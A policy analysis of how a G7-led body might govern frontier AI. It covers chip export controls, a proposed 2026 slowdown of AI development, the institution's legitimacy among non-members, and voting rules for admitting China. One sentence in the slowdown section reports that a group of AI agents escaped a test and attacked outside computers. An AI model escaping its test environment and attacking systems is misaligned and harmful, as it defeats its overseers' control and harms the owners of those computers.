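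The controls have also pushed China to build its own supply. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of it, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned 500,000. Chinese factories aimed to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

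Market share exaggerates the change, though. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling, the Chinese share of the remaining sales rises even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Huawei's total output of computing power is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chan expects Chinese chips to trail in performance for the foreseeable future. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

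Chan concludes that the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. If so, the United States would get the best terms by offering a deal soon, while its leverage is high. The long wait for the H200 chips that Washington approved for sale in 2026 suggests that this leverage may already be declining, because Chinese officials had their own worries about buying them.

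Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors extending the American lead because this would buy time to manage the risks and increase US leverage. That is right only if Beijing responds to a longer lead by bargaining. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI, in order to act before the advantage became permanent. No one knows how large a lead would provoke such a response, so a policy of making the lead as large as possible risks provoking one.

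### The slowdown that AI companies proposed in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked outside computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

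Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each frontier company. Anthropic promised to give this access whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This is close to the case for starting in the G7, although Amodei did not say that the G7 should run the process.

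*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Amodei feared that Chinese projects would otherwise get ahead, take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and give China military dominance if they succeeded. He therefore wanted the US government to lengthen the lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of models.

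Amodei was also candid about what China might accept. Parekh lists four possible agreements from the essay:

| Agreement with Beijing | Amodei's view of its chances |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI for biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI, modelled on the US–Soviet missile talks | Just about possible |
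| A full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

Beijing rejected the proposal within two days. The commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to restrict its chips, computing power and models. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering".

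Xiang's objection has some force. In November, Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Under that policy, China would not get chips, probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer, in return for joining. It would have to accept limits in return for models, markets and safety, and the models are worth less to China because it already has its own.

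Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also opposed any moratorium. He thought it would give up the US's competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts it quotes thought that both the Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed a moratorium aimed to contain China. Chinese readers therefore had little reason to treat the slowdown as a concession.

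Leicht's co-author, Scott Singer, thinks China's refusal probably reflects current rivalry and may not last. He thinks Beijing could change its mind as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. By the end of that month, the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, which supports his view a little, though neither requires anyone to slow down. Singer also warned that the science of verification is young and nobody yet knows which promises about AI development outsiders can check.

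Other analysts wanted Washington to raise the subject directly with Beijing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss a slowdown in AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended using the same talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Both proposals would involve China before there was a finished set of rules for it to reject.

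At the end of November, Anthropic, acting alone, postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models, and Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

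| Measure | Median delay, by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

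A six-week delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days because its other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the setback. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new AI model, so each generation arrives later and starts helping to develop the next one later. Gould and Bostock explain that even during the wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

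If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the 60-day wait would use up about four months of an American lead that has averaged seven. The United States could probably accept that loss without China's agreement, but it would have no margin if the lead were only four months, the minimum Epoch AI found. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the lead. Lifland thinks even that would be too short, and that making the risk very small would require many years and probably an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it was serious, and negotiate hard. It would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

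## Whether other states would accept rules begun by seven rich democracies

An agreement to slow AI for many years would have to survive elections, trade disputes and the temptation to cheat. Penalties would help, but a government that complies only to keep its supply of chips will stop once it can make its own. Governments have a steadier reason to comply if they believe the institution has *legitimacy*, meaning a right to set the rules. Critics of starting with the G7 doubt that the other 186 members of the United Nations would see seven rich democracies as legitimate.

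### What makes an international body legitimate

A body can draw legitimacy from who makes its decisions (input) or from what the decisions achieve (output). A G7 institution would begin with little input legitimacy among non-members, so it would have to rely on results.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) also distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. In either sense, legitimacy gives governments a reason to follow a rule whatever they think of its content. For example, if a legitimate AI institution required extra tests for models above a certain size, Brazil would have a reason to comply even if its own experts would have drawn the line elsewhere.

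Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of the right to rule. The consent of all states fails because it gives tyrannies a veto, and a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better but not sufficient, because weak democracies have little choice but to join a body like the World Trade Organization, and strong ones tend to neglect foreigners' interests. The third test, a world election, fails because nobody can hold one.

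By their own standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It should not persist in serious injustice, it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct should match its stated aims. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge all this and to challenge its goals. An institution that meets more of these conditions has a stronger claim to legitimacy.

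A G7 institution would do better on this standard than its critics might expect. The standard does not require China's consent, because China is not a democracy. Democracies such as India, Brazil and South Africa must continue to consent, but they need not have been founders. They also need a real chance to refuse, which they would lack if their companies had to meet the institution's rules to sell AI in rich countries.

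A body that tested models for dangerous flaws would probably avoid serious injustice, though some governments might call it unjust for not helping countries that lack computers. Buchanan and Keohane warn against this kind of reasoning, which they call "duty dumping". An institution does not acquire a duty just because it has the money and nobody else is doing the job.

A separate G7 body would be difficult to justify if the G20, which includes China, could run the same tests with little extra delay. The G20 currently has no such body, so the case for using the G7 depends partly on larger groups' failure to act.

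The plan to admit other states later carries the risk that the founders will declare the institution open to all and then keep India or China waiting for years, contradicting their stated aims. A coalition that openly admitted only democracies would not have that problem, though it might have other faults.

Openness would be difficult too, because G7 leaders negotiate in private and some test results would help attackers. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so buyers assume the worst. An AI institution could keep a working cyberattack secret but let inspectors from non-member countries check that it had tested every company's models equally strictly.

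The arguments so far concern whether governments ought to accept the institution, but finding out whether people would accept it requires asking them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

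Survey respondents in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and Britain preferred international rules on AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their support for regulating AI was among the highest. The Chinese public may therefore share its leaders' reluctance to accept outside rules, though surveys in an authoritarian state need some caution.

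Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was only about three percentage points, compared with twelve for safety over innovation. The survey also had no question about who should write the international rules. People in three large countries outside the G7 seem open to such rules in general, but they might answer differently if told that the G7 had drafted them.

### How many states have been left out

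The most widely cited figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN expert advisory body. The experts counted how many of seven international initiatives from outside the UN each member state had joined. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

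Seven states belonged to all seven initiatives, and they were exactly the members of the G7. Another 118 states belonged to none.

| UN regional group | States | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Only G7 members could join the G7's own statement, so the first figure is less striking than it looks. Leaving out that statement would raise it from seven to nine, because two other states belonged to all six remaining initiatives, but would not change the figure of 118.

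That larger number also calls for caution, because the experts left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, in which every region could take part. They also did not separate states that nobody invited from states that did not want to join. The OECD, for instance, lets non-members adopt its principles.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, still uses these figures two years later. It adds a newer count from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). Only six of the 40 countries in the index had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The index covers too few countries to update the figure of 118.

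More governments have endorsed recent texts. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) reports that 64 nations signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, the New Delhi summit's declaration had 91 endorsements, according to Chronicle India's *Three More Nations Join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Some of the 91 were international organisations, so at least 102 of the UN's 193 members had not endorsed it.

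The G7 countries no longer always sign the same AI statements. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) notes that Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, while France, China and India signed. If the UN experts added that statement to their list, Britain would no longer have signed everything on it.

Countries outside the main agreements have been writing their own AI policies. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) found that the Global South, which includes China, produced 20 percent of recorded AI policy initiatives in 2017 and 38 percent in 2024. A government that already has its own policy may be less willing to adopt one from the G7.

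Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, reviewed treaties, declarations, standards and summits to see what part the "Global Majority" had played, but did not make a new count of all states. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. They conclude that a country is included only if it helps originate an agreement, and that being invited to sign a finished text is not enough.

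Helping to negotiate rules does not guarantee that a state will accept them. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but by July 2025 neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it. All five support the OECD's AI principles. The convention, unlike the principles, is binding, which may matter more to these governments than who wrote the rules. They had also had less than a year to sign it.

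### What a narrow start could cost

The founders might write the rules around their own concerns. The United Nations experts found that the main initiatives gave little attention to several subjects that matter to other regions, including access to computing power, training for officials and engineers, and the use of AI in war. Guey and colleagues scored each body from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. They gave the G7's Hiroshima process 0 and the UN's panel and dialogue 2.

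This is good evidence that the choice of founders affects the agenda. A narrow agenda does not necessarily harm anyone, but unequal enforcement would. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI institution that depended on US support might likewise enforce its rules less strictly against American developers.

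Rivals could also present the institution as a colonial project or a Western bloc, and Beijing could draw on existing criticism to do so. Okolo and Raji describe poorer countries' dependence on foreign AI as "technological colonialism", and they report that Rwanda took a "decolonial" approach in its national AI strategy. A text from Fudan University cites developing countries' weak role in international rule-making in arguing for China's action plan.

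So the complaint is already useful to a rival, but it is much less clear that it has changed any government's decision. The 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up WAICO may have done so to get cheap models or investment. More than twice as many have joined the Hiroshima Friends Group, which suggests that many governments don't object to the G7 writing the rules when this places no burden on them.

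The evidence that late joiners comply less is thin. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives results from an index of responsible AI policies, in which researchers found signs of implementation in 55 percent of the cases where countries had active frameworks, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South. But these were the countries' own national frameworks, so resentment of foreign rule-makers is unlikely to explain the gap. Shortages of money and trained staff are more plausible causes, and a vote in an AI institution would not fix them. Founding members also fall short, as Britain did when the Financial Action Task Force evaluated it.

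Company heads may have more influence than most governments. About a dozen AI companies had seats at the Évian lunch, while roughly 150 governments had no seat and were not represented by the EU. The problem goes beyond the G7. Tanner and colleagues describe a commission that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched in July 2026 to bring together heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

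Guests at a lunch do not get a vote, however, and Natorski found that governments still negotiate the final texts themselves. The UN experts put more weight on what happens outside the meetings, where the leading companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. Both can be right, since a company that designs a model makes many choices that no treaty addresses.

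The damage to an institution's standing might vary by country. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to be in charge of AI rules. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

### Would good results be enough?

Some defenders of starting with the G7 expect other states to accept the rules if they produce good results. Governments have adopted financial rules they had no part in writing, including those of the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force.

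But countries could lose business with foreign banks if they refused, so their compliance doesn't show whether officials thought the rules were fair or thought the rule-makers had the right to set them. Buchanan and Keohane point to a similar problem in trade. They cite research that found poor countries consented only nominally to the new rules negotiated in 1986–94, because the alternatives were so unattractive.

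Recent AI initiatives have the same ambiguity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 47 governments supporting the OECD's AI principles, nine of them from outside the OECD. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, about six months after it began. States clearly will join something they did not design if it offers them a benefit or demands little. It is unclear whether they would comply once doing so became burdensome, and a new AI institution would at first have no results to show them.

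Defenders can also say that universal bodies give weak states less of a voice than their membership lists suggest. Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, describes UN negotiations on AI in which some delegations co-sponsor resolutions and work on technical wording while others are virtually absent. A small government may have nobody to send, but it can send someone next time and can vote in the General Assembly, whereas a state outside a G7 institution has no seat or vote there.

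Buchanan and Keohane offer a better argument for an unequal institution. They think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from those that act outside any institution. On that view, a G7 body that constrained American companies could be good for Kenya even if Kenya had no vote. This is a reason to prefer a G7 body to having no body at all, but not a reason to prefer it to one with wider membership.

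### How long a narrow start stays reasonable

The UN experts accept that governments may begin in small groups while they experiment, but think wide representation becomes more important as the rules mature. By contrast, Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and argues for many separate initiatives, because the technology is complex and changes quickly.

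*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for including everyone may be effectiveness, more than fairness, because dangerous actors can move or hide their location. If so, the G7 can wait to include other states while its members compare testing methods, but it should include them by the time it tries to enforce limits that a developer could escape by moving abroad.

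The G7 could make up for a narrow start by consulting widely, publishing its reasons and promising to include more states by a set date. Of these, wide consultation has the clearest evidence of being feasible, since the UN did it before the Global Dialogue. But collecting opinions is easier than acting on them. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure that national regulators use, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites objections before adopting it. If the institution also had to answer the main objections in public, outsiders could see which ones it had ignored.

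It is reasonable to expect governments to trust a decision more if they can read and check the published reasons for it. This expectation rests mainly on argument, and nobody has tested it on a G7 AI institution.

There is even less precedent for a promise to admit other states by a set date. China joined the earlier financial and nuclear bodies when a crisis or a commercial interest made it possible, not on a timetable the founders had published. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends setting criteria for who takes part in AI summits and reviewing them periodically. A founding text could go further and make the institution's mandate expire after, say, three years unless a wider group of states renewed it. This would be more credible than a general welcome to future members because the founders would lose the mandate if they delayed.

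### Voice or endorsement in the Friends Group

The G7 could try these remedies with the Hiroshima Friends Group, its existing group of outside supporters. Members' options when they disagree with the text are a better measure of their influence than the group's size.

A country that joins the Friends Group can currently do very little to change the G7's code. Members joined after the code was finished, and when the reporting framework changed in May 2026, the update came on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting. A member can raise objections at the group's meetings or leave, but nothing obliges the G7 to reopen its text. Joining is therefore a form of endorsement. UN experts warned in 2024 that opening the Hiroshima process to supporters might not produce legitimacy quickly or widely enough.

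The G7 could give countries that endorse its rules a limited say by sending them the next draft before adopting it, answering their objections in public, and putting a rule back on the agenda when a fixed number of them request it. None of this would require a treaty, though the United States would have to agree.

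## How China and other AI powers could become full participants

A right to comment on G7 drafts would still leave China with less say than any member. China could become a full participant only if Beijing wanted that and Washington agreed. The two governments' conduct at international AI meetings since 2023 gives some idea of what each is willing to sign.

### What China and the United States have signed

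Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and called for joint research into the risks. The signatories included the United States, China and every other AI power except Taiwan. A G7 member has therefore already convened nearly all the AI powers, although it did so outside the G7 and asked them to commit to very little.

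On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments could test frontier models together with the companies that make them. It consisted of the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and did not include China.

The same group adopted the Seoul Declaration, which drew partly on the G7's Hiroshima code, at a summit South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024. Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, also issued a broader statement. China endorsed neither document, but a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was one of 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

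Government institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network that November to compare their methods of testing models. The United States was its first chair, and China was not a member. In early 2025, China announced its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The G7 digital ministers want to draw on the network's work, and a G7 body that grew out of the network would start without China.

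The two powers reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hurt the leading countries and paralyse AI development. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) took his remarks as a sign that the administration might move away from multilateral governance.

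Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. But the same month Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," EconoTimes reported. American endorsement of a summit declaration is therefore weak evidence that the United States would support an international institution to govern AI.

| Text or group | China | United States |
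|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley session on testing, November 2023 | Outside | Took part |
| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed neither | Signed both |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Outside | First chair |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

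China has mostly signed the broad texts and stayed outside the work on testing. It is not clear that anyone offered it a place in that work, so its absence doesn't prove that it would refuse one. China's decision not to sign the Seoul ministers' statement is better evidence of reluctance, because governments as different as Kenya's and Saudi Arabia's signed it. None of these texts provided for inspections or penalties, so they cannot show whether either power would accept such measures.

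### Carney's meeting with Xi

Carney met Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, the day before the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) opened there. According to the Canadian account, which EconoTimes summarised, the leaders recognised AI's potential and risks and agreed to strengthen cooperation on governing it. They did not name a body to do the work or set a timetable.

AI is less prominent in the Chinese account. In Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026), Carney mentions it in a list of areas for cooperation, between agricultural products and tourism, and Xi talks about upholding the authority of the United Nations. The Canadian government's announcements that day covered tariffs, flights, scholarships and a trade mission, but not AI, according to the press release reproduced in Meanwhile… back up North's *Carney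 meets Zi Jinping* (2026).

Carney was more specific at the summit, where he said it was "past time" to develop governance frameworks and suggested that countries begin by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He doesn't seem to have said who would organise this. The day before, Chen Xu, the Chinese official chairing APEC's preparatory meetings, had announced that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but he gave no details, according to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026).

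ABC News' *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties* (2026) explained that Canada wants closer ties with Beijing partly because its relations with the United States are strained. That makes Carney a more plausible go-between in Beijing, but Washington, which can veto anything the G7 does, may trust him less. China also seems interested in working with the United States itself. Xinhua reported that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards".

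### Five routes to membership

China could attend as an observer and become a member after passing an evaluation, as it did at the Financial Action Task Force. Assessors would check whether Chinese authorities can make developers test their models, report incidents and withdraw dangerous systems. This would reassure the founders because China would have to show that it could carry out the rules before it could vote on them. But the founders would also set the criteria, judge whether China met them and decide when to vote on its membership, so they could delay its admission indefinitely.

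The United States might do worse than China in an honest evaluation. Chinese rules already require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though much of that assessment concerns political content. In its order of June 2026, the United States asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but only voluntarily, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. If the body evaluated its founders too, the United States could fail a test it had helped to write for China, but if the body evaluated only newcomers, China would have good grounds to complain.

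The founding text could limit delay by requiring a vote within a year of an application. Any government that voted no would have to name the standard China had failed to meet.

**A technical group on shared dangers.** The founders could invite China to join a group that dealt only with incidents and loss of control. When members warned each other about an incident, they would typically describe what kind of system was involved, what it did, how its operators stopped it and what other developers should check. They would not share the model or any working attack code. The group could start within months, since its members would not have to agree about chips or democracy first. It would also fit Carney's suggestions in Shenzhen and the plans for an incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September.

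The group would be a good first step, but it would not make China a full participant. China could have an equal vote inside the group but would have no vote in the body that set the standards. Its experts might supply the evidence for a rule that their government had no say in. The founders might also find this arrangement comfortable and never offer China more.

**Mutual recognition with WAICO.** A G7 body and WAICO could each accept the other's test results, so that a model tested in Shanghai could go on sale in Toronto without being tested again. Neither superpower would have to join an organisation the other side had designed. WAICO would probably have to build a testing programme first, since its early documents are mostly about development.

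Developers might choose the more lenient tester. Suppose the G7's laboratory misses 5 of every 100 dangerous models and WAICO's misses 20. If either certificate is enough, a developer with something to hide will go to WAICO, and up to 20 of every 100 dangerous models will get through. If every model needs both certificates, and the two laboratories make their mistakes independently, only one of every 100 will get through. But then every developer has to test twice, which recognition was supposed to avoid.

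The two bodies could first test the same models separately and compare the results, then recognise only the tests on which they agreed. Each would also need the right to stop trusting the other. Aviation regulators have that right, even though they rely on one another's safety certificates. China, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States did.

**Transfer to the G20.** The G7 could found the body and later hand it to the G20, where China, India, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are already equal members. The body would keep its staff and testing methods, while the new members would adopt their own charter. The G20's financial officials are already raising the subject with it. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20 in August 2026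 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders".

A transfer would need the consent of every G20 member, but only once, and the body could then use its own voting rule. It could also include countries outside the G20, as the Financial Stability Board, which reports to the G20, does with Singapore and the Netherlands. The larger difficulty is that Russia would join along with China. G7 governments that are arming Ukraine would have to share warnings about dangerous AI models with Moscow, and some would probably refuse.

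**An invitation to found the body.** The G7 could publish a short list of conditions and invite any AI power that accepted them to help write the charter. For example, each founder might have to report serious incidents, let a joint team test its most capable models, and accept the same evaluation as everyone else. This is the only one of the five routes that gives China a vote on the first rules. China's response to a public invitation would also show whether Wang meant what he said about discussing rules together.

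China could use its participation to stall. The founders could guard against this by setting a date on which they would go ahead with whoever had accepted. The United States similarly began drafting the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency without the Soviet Union. The G7 could also choose its conditions because it knew that Beijing would refuse them. The best check on that is whether the United States meets the conditions itself, and at present it would not meet the one on joint testing.

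Governments can combine these routes. The technical group could start work while the charter was still being negotiated, which would give American and Chinese officials some experience of working together before they had to agree on anything binding. The reverse order would be harder, because China would have less influence over the charter once the founders had signed it.

### Who could block what

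The value of a seat depends on the voting rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the body has 15 members with one vote each: the G7 countries, China, India, South Korea, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and the Netherlands. Suppose also that each government independently rejects one draft in five.

| Rule | Can the United States or China block alone? | Can India block alone? | Can the G7 countries block together? | Chance that a draft passes |
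|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5% |
| Two-thirds majority (10 votes) | No | No | Yes | 94% |
| Two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China | Yes | No | Yes | 62% |

Real governments don't vote independently, and the United States and China would probably disagree more often than this, so the last figure is too high. Still, the differences between the rules are large. Consensus protects every member but allows almost no decisions. A simple two-thirds majority allows many, though some would be useless. For example, thirteen members could adopt a limit on training over the objections of the United States and China, which together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, but the limit would have little effect unless those two chose to obey it.

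The two-thirds rule would also favour the founders. Six votes are enough to block, so the G7 could stop any proposal even if one member voted for it, while China would need five allies. The G7 would need only three more votes to pass a measure, such as an order to inspect Chinese laboratories. China would be unwise to join without further protection.

Requiring the consent of both the United States and China would provide that protection and treat the two countries equally. But India would have a vote and no veto, so it would not be a full participant in the strict sense.

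The body could reduce this inequality by using different voting rules for different decisions. Limits on AI development would need a two-thirds majority that included both powers, because such limits cannot work without them. Budgets, appointments and testing methods would need only a two-thirds majority. The staff could issue urgent warnings without a vote. No member should vote on a finding about its own conduct, because otherwise either power could veto evidence against itself.

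### Obstacles on both sides

American *export controls* would not end when China joined. The founders could leave chips out of the charter, as Bessent did in his proposal for an incident system, but they would have to deal with them again when they set up verification. To prove that it was complying with a limit on computing power, China would have to declare its chips, and smuggled ones may make up about a third of what it has. No Chinese official would declare the smuggled chips if American prosecutors could use the declaration. Members might have to promise to use declarations only to check compliance with the limit, and many in the US Congress would call that an amnesty for smugglers.

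Testing exposes secrets of both the developer and the testers. The developer has to reveal how its model works, or at least let outsiders probe it at length. The testers have to protect their questions, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is itself dangerous, and because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. One solution is for each country to run the tests on its own soil, with foreign observers present, and to report results in agreed categories without the details. American and Chinese officials would then have to receive the same level of detail about each other's models. China would not be a full participant if the G7 members kept a fuller version of the results for themselves.

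*Verification* would put foreign inspectors in some of the most sensitive buildings in both countries. This has precedents. The United States and China already admit international inspectors to private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Utah and Americans did the same at one in Russia, so each side could check what came out without learning everything that happened inside.

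Inspectors might monitor a data centre in a similar way, by counting the chips that go in and measuring the electricity it uses. This would show how much computing power a site had, but not how it was used. A forbidden training run is also much harder to recognise than a missile. Camp and Bachman recommended bringing more scientists and technical experts into unofficial talks between the United States and China. These experts would be most useful on verification, because the two governments could agree in principle and still not know what inspectors should measure.

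The words *democratic values* would be easier to deal with. The Bletchley declaration, which China signed, called for the protection of human rights without requiring its signatories to be democracies. A charter could likewise set out what developers and governments must do without requiring a particular form of government. Some G7 governments would see this as a loss, because AI can help a state watch and control its citizens. They could keep working against those uses in a separate agreement among democracies, because a body that tests models for dangerous flaws doesn't need to settle that disagreement first.

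Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, but Beijing would not accept it as a member state. China and Taiwan have both been able to belong to APEC since 1991 because its members are "economies" and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". An AI body could use the same arrangement, or it could sign a separate agreement with Taiwan about chip records without giving it a seat. Even the United States did something similar in June 2026, when Taiwan endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative in a separate statement. A separate agreement would be easier for Beijing to tolerate, but it would give Taiwan duties without a vote.

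The last obstacle is *the war in Ukraine*. The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026. In their *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026), they condemned China for providing Russia with "weapons, military training and dual-use components" and said they intended to keep taking action against China, North Korea and Iran. Advanced chips are dual-use components, so this dispute is close to the subject of any AI agreement.

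A week later Carney, whose foreign minister had joined in that declaration, discussed AI with Xi. Governments can evidently condemn China and negotiate with it in the same month, but it would be harder for one organisation to do both. If the AI body were a branch of the G7, Chinese officials would be working under the same name as the ministers who had just condemned their government. A separate charter, secretariat and membership list would help, and so would suspending members only for breaking the body's own rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

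### The other AI powers

The G7 has not settled how to include friendly countries either. When its digital ministers met in October 2026, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined them only for the session on protecting young people online. 春夏冬 reported that the session on frontier AI security was for the G7, the EU and the OECD. Yet the French chair's statement described the opportunities and risks of frontier models as global by nature. Four months earlier, at Évian, France had involved the same five countries throughout the discussions.

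**South Korea** has the strongest case for an immediate seat. It produced five notable models in 2025, more than Canada, France and Britain combined, and its companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. It has taken part in the work on testing since the Bletchley summit and helped found the international network of AI safety institutes. The G7 would not have to evaluate it or change any rules. South Korea might hesitate mainly for commercial reasons, because Samsung and SK hynix have large factories in China. A body that included China, or at least was not directed against it, would be safer for South Korea to join.

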